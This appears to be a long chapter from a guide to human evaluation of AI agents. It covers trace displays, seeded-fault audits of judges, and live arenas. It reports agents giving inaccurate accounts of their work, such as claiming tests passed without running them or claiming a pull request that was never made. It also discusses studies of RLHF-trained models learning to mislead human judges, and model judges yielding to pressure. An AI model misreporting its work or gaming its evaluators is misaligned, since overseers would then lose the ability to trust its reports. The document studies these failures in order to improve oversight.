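The participants described the trace as wordy and repetitive, and had trouble finding their place again after looking away. But the display did not cause every problem. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

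### Three ways to shorten the record

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows showing their order. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases. The specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. In all three, clicking an item opened the relevant screenshots with the important part highlighted, and the full trace was available alongside.

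Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct, or could say they had too little information. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
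| Average time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst displays differed by six verdicts. Each display had its own set of tasks, and an easier set could have produced the same ranking. The times are even harder to interpret, partly because they include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. The citation display was the fastest on wrong answers and the slowest on right ones, which probably has more to do with the tasks than with the display.

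Participants' written explanations are more informative than these differences. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium task would encourage this mistake, because it would show the agent taking sensible steps (searching for prices, opening the ticket page and adding up the costs) without showing that one of the prices was a guess. With a checklist, the judge checks whether the agent found each price, which is closer to what the judge needs to know.

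People using the checklist couldn't see how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Participants ranked the full trace last for general preference, but the eight who were asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first on average.

### Linking a checklist to the trace

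The third study combined the two in one display, with the full trace on one side and a checklist on the other. The checklist linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross that the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark that the agent hadn't found out. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

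| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per verdict | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 instead of 35, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe as no meaningful effect. The published averages imply that, with either display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and approved the other 11. The whole gain came from people rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display.

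Participants did catch those errors about 15% faster, but this result is uncertain. The estimated difference was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower. The increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers was 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval (0.01 to 1.88) that only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, it is a serious drawback, because a judge who is sure of a wrong verdict has little reason to look again, and a developer who gives confident answers more weight would give more weight to mistakes.

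The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants therefore saw some of the agent's errors repeated in a form that looked like an independent check.

The study used handmade annotations, so it also can't show how well an automatic version would work. A model that chose the requirements and highlights would add its own mistakes. Unrestricted web access may have hidden some benefit, since many participants did parts of the task themselves whichever display they had. Several admitted they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

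### Looking up facts and noticing faults

Other researchers have reported larger gains from better displays, but on an easier task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, shows on a timeline how the agent spent its time, and previews the files it produced. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in the agent's standard dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to the gap.

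*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents coding runs as diagrams of connected actions, with failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, half with the diagram and half with an ordinary text log. They were right 95% of the time with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds with the diagram compared with 100 with the log.

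Both studies gave people a question and measured how quickly they could answer it from the trace. In the AgentGUI study, the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. The people checking the aquarium task had a harder problem because they first had to realise that the youth price was worth checking. Faster lookup still lets a judge with 20 minutes check more items, but it doesn't help them decide which ones to check.

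Red marks help with that only when a tool has reported an error. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a user found three red steps in a long run. In the first, a search tool had reached its usage limit, which did no harm. The other two showed why the agent had never written the web page he wanted. An estimated ticket price would not have been marked red. It is a silent defect, meaning a fault that triggers no visible warning. A coding study in the next section tests how often people miss such defects.

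Another approach is to display the agent's choices. Suh and colleagues show a research run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and explain why it made each choice. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one using the tree and other new views, the other using a chat log beside a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items, with 22 postponed and 6 rejected options.

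The chat log contained the same options, but participants had trouble finding them. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with the new views and 3.8 with the log, and all 14 preferred the new views for this purpose. However, the researchers measured only how well people felt they understood. That is weak evidence that the tree leads to better verdicts, because in another study a new display raised confidence without helping people catch more errors.

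### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many people start a review by reading the agent's own report of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the 355,942 actions recorded in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, agents mentioned 9.4% of their actions. A language model asked to reconstruct the list of actions from the report alone recovered about a fifth of it.

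These figures are a weaker measure of honesty than they may seem, because they depend heavily on the lengths of the report and the session. The method matched each claim to at most one action, and the median report contained four claims, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length could cover only 7% of the actions in a 59-action session. Nobody would want a report that listed every file the agent had opened. The useful finding is that the reports were equally incomplete whether or not the agent had followed its plan, so a judge can't take a normal-looking report as a sign that the run went as intended.

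Length is less likely to explain a second result. The researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the plan and how much in the log. When an agent had followed its plan, its report was closer to the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. The relationship hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of all three sequences. Four claims and six types of action are a coarse measure, and the result doesn't show that agents intended to mislead anyone.

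Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposed change for other developers to review, but the log contained no such action. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found support for 36. These were the difficult cases, so the share of all claims with support may be quite different.

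Using a second model to check the agent's report may not solve the problem. The model in this study found support for 66 of the same 99 claims. It accepted 37 that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Summaries written by such a model could repeat the agent's overstatements while appearing to be an independent check.

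In a similar example outside coding, one of Suh and colleagues' participants concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset it was supposed to use. The 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed before designing their diagram had learned to doubt such summaries and preferred to see actions and results they could check.

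### How developers spot-check

Few people read an entire agent run, even when their job depends on the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents for work every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, using four shortcuts.

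One way to review a run is to read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it. One developer said "I just look at the plan" and didn't care what happened in between. But the plan is poor evidence of what the agent did. The agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Dropping a step is often harmless, and sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need human corrections later.

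Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This check is only as reliable as the tests, as several developers recognised and METR's study of AI-written changes showed. A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanations or its list of changes for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know, where they were least able to catch mistakes. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although two agents, like two judges, can make the same mistake.

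Some developers were much more thorough. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others complained that they had to review everything again after asking for a correction, since the agent might have changed something else too. A display that showed only what had changed since the last review would save them much of that work.

The interviews suggest that a judge will probably look at a few things and stop, so the screen should start with whatever is most likely to change the verdict. However, 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and their tasks were fairly small. The interviews also can't show how often each shortcut leads to an error.

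### Finding the evidence behind a decision

Choosing those things is difficult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do it for software projects. It has three sets of 100 examples. The set closest to reviewing a long run uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model must identify the decision that the user should have been asked to check, and cite the evidence for it.

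The researchers compared giving a model the raw trace with giving it what they call evidence-linked views. A program makes these views by grouping the trace into units, each containing a request, the agent's actions and its response, and arranging the units by task. Every item keeps a reference to the original message or tool result. The program uses no language model, so it can't add a step that isn't in the trace. The model then makes its judgement from the views.

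The eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 51% of sessions when given the raw trace and 56% when given the views. The gain was larger in another set, where the researchers had changed five behaviours in each program without making any existing test fail. The average score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that set involves reading a finished program rather than a run.

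Longer sessions were harder for models as well as people. The share of sessions in which the three models selected any correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The views raised the figure for the longest third by 11 points, but the models still selected no correct evidence in almost half of those sessions. A builder could use such a model to suggest where a judge should look, but shouldn't hide the parts it didn't select.

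No human judges took part, so it is unknown whether people would find the views easier to use than a trace. The researchers also tried the views on five research tasks with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, adding instructions for it to review its own decisions. In one case, a check of an online service had passed, but the agent had reused a saved reply and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the views and instructions, and in none without them. The researchers selected these examples, and the review instructions may have mattered as much as the views.

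### Choosing what to put on the screen

For most tasks with a definite answer, a checklist of outcomes, with the trace one click away, is a better starting point than a diagram of the process. The evidence for this is mainly participants' explanations of their mistakes, since the difference in accuracy was small and the tasks differed. A process view should come first when the process is part of the task, such as when an agent has to get approval before sending an invoice. It also suits open-ended research, where a judge may want to know why the agent abandoned a promising idea.

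As far as possible, a program should write the factual parts of the summary from the log, such as the files that changed, the commands that ran and the pages the agent opened. A model can then group these facts and suggest which ones matter, linking each statement to the evidence. The agent's own message can stay on the page, labelled as written by the agent.

A claim about results should link to the evidence for it, so "all tests pass" should link to the test run and its output. If the log contains no test run, the display should show that. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend marking such claims. A green tick should appear only when something other than the agent's own statement supports the claim.

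With the made-up prices from earlier, a summary of the aquarium run might look like this:

| Item | Status | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passes save $50 | Calculation |
| Adult ticket | Found: $40 | Screenshot of the ticket page |
| Ticket for the 5-year-old | Not found; agent used $20 | The two pages it searched |
| Residency | Assumed non-resident; residents pay 20% less | Ticket form |
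| Dates | Assumed the same price for all four visits | Price calendar |

A judge could see within a minute that the answer rests on a guess, mainly because the third row shows a search that found nothing. A summary of successful steps would have left that search out. Listing the pages the agent searched also lets the judge think of one it missed. Participants in the third study wanted this kind of help because they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had looked everywhere it should.

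The judge needs to treat the assumptions in the last two rows differently. The instruction didn't mention where the family lived or when they would visit, so the agent had to assume something. Whether that makes the answer wrong depends on the judging instructions, which could require the agent to state such assumptions or give a range of savings.

An agent makes many assumptions in a long run, and listing them all would recreate the problem of the wordy trace. It makes sense to start with the ones that would change the answer most. In this example, residency matters more than the guessed ticket price because it reduces the true saving from $90 to $2. A program can sometimes calculate an assumption's effect by repeating the final sum with the alternative value. When it can't, a person who knows the task has to decide the order, and may overlook an assumption for the same reason the judge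 would.

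## Testing whether judges notice failures

Judges may not notice that a run has failed, even when the evidence is on the screen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication. Looking up the references would have exposed the invented ones. To find out how often judges would miss such errors, a builder has to test the judges on work that contains them.

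### Why agreement and confidence aren't enough

Judges can agree and all be wrong, as with the robot hand in front of the ball, and their confidence is no better a guide to whether they are right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a short statement that tests whether a function's result is right, and about half of these were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for correct and incorrect assertions alike, whether or not they had judged them correctly.

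Some builders ask judges to explain their answers, as the BASALT organisers did, but people can write convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot responses and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, their justifications were as long as usual and took as long to write. One person praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

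A reward model that predicts preferences well isn't good evidence that its training labels are correct, either. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the preference labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook.

### Running a seeded-fault audit

In a seeded-fault audit, the builder mixes runs with known ground truth into the judges' ordinary work and counts two kinds of mistake:

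false acceptance rate = flawed runs approved / flawed runs judged

false rejection rate = sound runs rejected / sound runs judged

The builder needs both, because a judge who rejects every run never approves a flawed one. Golden questions work similarly, but their main purpose is to find careless judges. An audit tests the whole setup, including the display, the instructions and the time allowed, so a poor result isn't necessarily the judges' fault.

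The builder can plant a fault by taking a correct run and changing one thing so that the outcome is wrong. In the duplicate-order task, for example, the agent could cancel the order meant for the other warehouse. The agent's explanation has to change too, or the mismatch will reveal the fault. The builder should also write down what evidence would expose each fault and check that judges can see it. If they can't, the audit is testing the display rather than the judges. Real failures are more realistic, but the builder only has those that somebody has already noticed, so the subtlest are likely to be missing.

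The proportion of runs that are flawed can affect how often judges notice the flaws. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined the results of 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for targets such as weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts towards answering "no target", so the average shift may be too high. Reviewing an agent's run is also very different from searching an X-ray. Still, an audit in which half of the runs are flawed may overestimate how well judges notice failures in their usual work.

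Matching the real share of flawed runs can require a large audit. If 5% of an agent's runs are flawed, an audit needs 1,000 runs to include 50 flawed ones, compared with 200 runs at a share of 25%. One solution is to spread the audit over months of normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar practice at airports, which project stored images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags to measure screeners' performance on the job.

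To hide the planted runs, the builder should give them the same format as the other runs, place them at random and avoid showing a judge the same fault twice. Telling judges that some runs are tests, without saying which, is fairer. The builder also needs a private list of the planted runs, so that nobody uses the flawed work and the judges' approvals of it don't end up in the reward model's training data.

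The builder should count misses separately for each type of fault, because the overall rate depends on which faults the audit happens to include. This requires a fairly large sample. If judges miss 20 of 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is about 28% to 54%, but if they miss 4 of 10 faults of one type, it widens to about 17% to 69%.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

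*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this kind. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in the other two, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand it over, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

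Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43, a false acceptance rate of 61%. That rate slightly overstates how often they missed the defect, because in four of those 43 tasks they recognised it but didn't manage to fix it. A judge who only had to approve or reject the code would have rejected those four.

| Task | Silent defect | What would expose it | Fixed |
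|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
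| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in different cases | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, although all of them were small errors in short programs. The researchers hadn't seen this difference in their pilot. The same people would have looked competent in an audit that used only the billing defect and almost useless in one that used only the class-merging defect.

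Most participants checked the code, but often not in a way that could reveal the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in only 40 did they test a risk related to the requirements. In many of the others, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they understood what it meant. They fixed 26 of those defects, plus two more that they found in other ways.

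Participants were usually confident even when they left a defect unfixed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks (79%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking causes success.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task they got right. Some people give high ratings to everything, so a builder can't use this question to compare judges. Gaze and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably separate successes from misses.

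Skill seemed to matter too. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But in Kaufman and Murali's study, programming experience didn't predict accuracy, so hiring senior programmers may not solve the problem.

### What a visible failure changed

Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. One plausible explanation is that a failure makes people suspicious and a single success makes them relax again.

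This contrast is fragile, however. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six. If those six people had fixed one more defect, a simple test comparing the two groups of tasks would no longer have found a significant difference. Across the whole study, participants did about equally well on silent defects that came before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). A builder might reasonably avoid relying on one early failure to keep judges alert, but the 9% is not a reliable estimate of what will happen elsewhere.

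There is better evidence that people improved between the two halves of the study. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had actually performed. Participants checked about as often as before, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they better recognised what the results meant. One said that failing a task they had felt good about "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain some of the gain, since there was no comparison group that didn't get this feedback.

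The study can't show how often programmers miss defects at work. The tasks were short, one participant described them as low-stakes, and the agent's first attempt was faulty in two-thirds of them. Programmers may check more carefully when more depends on the code, or less carefully if their agent rarely fails.

### How much an approval is worth

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 100 runs, of which 30 have silent defects. Judges catch 39% of the defects, the rate in the programming study, and approve every sound run. On average, they reject 11.7 flawed runs and approve the other 18.3, along with the 70 sound ones. Review therefore reduces the share of flawed runs only from 30% of all runs to about 21% of approved runs (18.3 / 88.3).

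The approval rate is also misleading as a measure of the agent. Judges approve 88% of the runs, but only 70% are sound. A builder who has audited the judges can correct for this:

true success rate = (approval rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

Here the corrected estimate is (0.883 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61 − 0) = 0.70, or 70%. The correction is sensitive to errors in the audit. If the false acceptance rate measured in the audit had been 50%, the estimate would have been 77%, and at 70% it would have been 61%. The correction also assumes that judges miss the agent's real faults as often as the planted ones.

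The builder can make approvals more reliable by improving either the judges or the agent. If judges caught 80% of defects, 8% of approved runs would be flawed. If instead the judges stayed the same and only 10% of runs had defects, 6% of approved runs would be flawed. But judges may become less watchful as defects become rarer, and if their catch rate then fell to 20%, the share of approved runs with flaws would rise to 8%.

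### How training can make failures harder to notice

An audit can go out of date if training changes the mistakes an agent makes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged work from each model before and after training with a reward that stood in for human approval. For the reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models. For programming, it depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

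| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions with the task's own reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. People approved the models' work more often, although it was barely more correct than before. Judges in the programming task could write and run their own tests, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Its wrong programs were harder to read, which made judges more dependent on their tests. These programs could still pass every test a judge wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one.

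Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. Their examination of the code showed that the reward models for the reading questions were never given the passage. The model being trained was given an extract too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions, so it could only guess and argue persuasively. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%.

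Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long inputs is common, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task's own reward model because real judges can't check a long article for every answer. That is a fair description of many judges, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to find the answer. The original paper also presented the training as ordinary and mentioned neither restriction.

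The critics didn't repeat the human study, and its finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. But the reading results are now weak evidence that ordinary training would have this effect. The programming results are stronger evidence, although about a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The critics didn't rerun that training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened problems explained most of the effect. It is a sensible precaution for a builder to repeat the audit after each major round of training and to include failures from the newly trained agent, because faults planted in the old agent's work won't show whether the new one has learned to pass the judges' usual tests.

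### Giving judges more time

Judges need enough time to look at the evidence. Wen and colleagues gave judges three minutes, but the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people could read in that time. The judges used the full three minutes, so a longer limit might well have helped them.

Extra time is less likely to help people who stop early because everything seems fine. Kaufman and Murali's programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 when they accepted one, but people who suspect an error stay to investigate it. None of these studies compared different time limits. In visual search, researchers have tried making people wait before answering and showing them which areas they hadn't looked at. Neither stopped people from missing rare targets, according to a review in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe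 trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

Judges can also spend more time on an agent by watching it work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative web designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. But it also increased people's mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they could miss things elsewhere on the page.

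### Requiring better checks

Listing the requirements and asking judges which example tested each one would be more useful than a rule that they must check the work before approving it. Nearly all participants in the programming study checked anyway, so the rule would have changed little there. In the billing task, the list would have had a visible gap next to "subtract refunds". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements, but they haven't tried it.

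The builder could also require judges to make one serious attempt to make the result fail. Kaufman and Murali asked ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they used intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Requiring an attempt would make judges look for a breaking example even in work they don't suspect.

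Judges who run tests should write down the expected result first. In five of the programming tasks, participants had evidence of a defect in front of them and didn't recognise it. Someone who has written "balance should be 0" is less likely to overlook a balance of 40. Judges should also vary their tests, because an agent trained on their approval may learn to pass the usual ones.

Each extra step takes time, and too many can make people careless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. They recommend pauses at a few strategic points and rotating reviewers before they tire. Both recommendations are reasonable, but this is a position paper and doesn't test them.

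### Help from another model

A second model can explain the work or look for faults in it. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments explaining what each assertion did gave no overall improvement in accuracy, even when they were exactly right. When the comments left out part of what the assertion did, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, though this difference may be due to chance. They were also significantly more confident with the incomplete comments. The comments came from models that are now several years old, and newer ones would probably leave out less.

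A model that gives its own verdict may be more useful, as long as nobody pushes it towards an answer. Wu tested 15 models as judges of chatbot responses. When a user calmly but wrongly told the models that they had chosen the other response, nine of them almost always corrected the user. Under explicit pressure to change their verdicts, the models typically did so about 91% of the time. A builder should therefore have the model assess the run before it sees the human judge's opinion or the agent's argument that its work is correct.

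Such a model adds more if it catches faults that people miss. If judges miss 61% of faults and the model misses 40%, both will miss 24% when their mistakes are independent, but 40% when the judges miss every fault that the model misses. The builder can find out which case is closer by testing both on the same planted faults. The builder should also test people with the model's verdict on the screen, because they may stop looking once it has approved a run.

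### Planting faults to keep judges alert

Planted faults may make judges more watchful. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar ones. They added trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment with 32 people, this raised the share of other targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making people expect more targets, not from the feedback alone.

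Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project in which only one of seven remedies, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets. It also increased false alarms. In the cancer-screening study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases didn't lead to more detections than having two people check each image.

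Caruso and colleagues found that people were more biased towards answering "nothing there" when they received feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. A builder whose agent seldom fails might therefore give judges feedback only on the planted faults.

The choice of planted faults also matters. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two different letters. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. If this carries over to judging agents, planting only wrong calculations would leave judges just as likely to miss an invented reference.

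## Balancing realism against ease of judgement

An audit measures how often judges miss failures on the task the builder chose. If the builder chose it because it was easy to judge, even perfect judging may reveal little about how the agent will behave in the work it eventually does. More realistic tasks reduce this problem, but they take longer to judge and often have no known correct answer.

### Five settings compared

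The table below lists five settings in rough order of realism, with the human time or money each required. The figures for the first three come from the delivery game, the BASALT competition and the playroom agents. The fourth setting is a sandboxed desktop, a virtual machine with ordinary software. Its figure comes from *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), whose reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking that 850 recordings did not satisfy a particular instruction. For the fifth setting, live tasks, *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) paid people about $8 an hour to set a web task, check the steps of two agents and vote for one, which took about 35 minutes. It approved 213 responses but could use only 109, so each usable comparison cost roughly $9.

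| Setting | What a non-expert can judge | Ground truth | Cost of judging | What a result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Nearly everything, after learning the rules | Complete, since a program can calculate every score | 7.5 to 15 cents per answer | Whether the agent copes with anything outside the rules |
| Game world | Visible results, such as a finished pen | Partial: the game stores positions but has no measure of beauty | $4.87 per comparison | Whether the skill carries over to other work |
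| Simulated home | Whether the agent followed an everyday instruction | Partial: the simulator stores where objects are | Watching a five-minute session | Grip, breakages and real people's habits |
| Sandboxed desktop | The visible output, but often not a wrong detail | A program for some tasks, careful review for others | 15 minutes per run | Effects on real accounts and colleagues |
| User's own live task | Whether the result suits the user | Usually none | About $9 per comparison | Whether the result is correct |

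Even careful review doesn't always produce ground truth. The AgentHorizon recordings show people, not agents, carrying out tasks that professional annotators had written. Reviewers still rejected 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of success because they couldn't be sure the person had followed the instruction.

### Four kinds of realism

A task can resemble the intended use in appearance, length, stakes or required subject knowledge. A builder can give up one of these and keep the others.

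Appearance matters most for robots, because they act on what their cameras show. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) turns videos of real robots into simulated copies of the same scenes, and people have made over 8,500 preference judgements on them. The copies keep much of the real appearance without needing a robot for each test. But a simulated cup can still slide unrealistically even if it looks right. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that even simulations built for visual and physical accuracy sometimes fail to predict how a robot will perform.

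Shortening a task, as with the charity's 60-file practice drive, makes it easier to judge but no longer tests whether the agent can remember what it read an hour earlier.

Real stakes are usually the easiest part of realism to give up. An agent can work on a copy of a firm's purchasing system, where a wrong cancellation does no harm. Judges may become lenient about harmless mistakes, so their instructions should tell them to treat each action as real. In one AgentHorizon recording, someone posts a project update to a channel for all staff, although the instruction paired with the recording didn't ask for it. No real colleague received the message, but a judge should still fail the run.

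Using only tasks that people can judge without subject knowledge can defeat the purpose of building the agent. A builder who needs an agent to prepare tax returns has to pay experts to judge its work or find users who already understand their own finances.

For an agent that does office work, it makes sense to give up realistic stakes first and realistic length second, while keeping at least a small test that requires subject knowledge.

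### How live arenas work

A live arena is a public platform where users set their own tasks and choose between the results of two unnamed agents. Live arenas have become the main recent way of making evaluation more realistic, because the person judging the results set the task and knows what they wanted. In the earlier aquarium example, a judge couldn't tell whether the agent was right to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, but the family would have known immediately. They would have been no better than the judge at noticing that the agent had guessed the youth price, though, because setting a task doesn't give a user the facts needed to check the result.

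Kovuru and Jannu's account of CoArena usefully describes how to design such a platform, but its figures are illustrative, so it isn't evidence that the design works. CoArena chooses the two agents without using anything the user submits. It prioritises agents with few comparisons and pairs whose result is hard to predict. It discards votes if the visible text names a model, or if one agent never ran because of an outage. It gives less weight to judges who favour one side of the screen, or who often vote faster than they could have read the results.

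Under this design, voters can label both results unacceptable, but the ranking counts that vote as a tie. Suppose two agents both fail on 90 of 100 tasks and each wins five of the other ten. They would get the same ratings as two agents that both succeed on 90 tasks and split the other ten evenly. A platform therefore needs to publish the share of "both bad" votes beside the ranking. Anupam and colleagues left this option out because they wanted to know which agent had made more progress when both failed. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the votes then don't show how often both agents failed.

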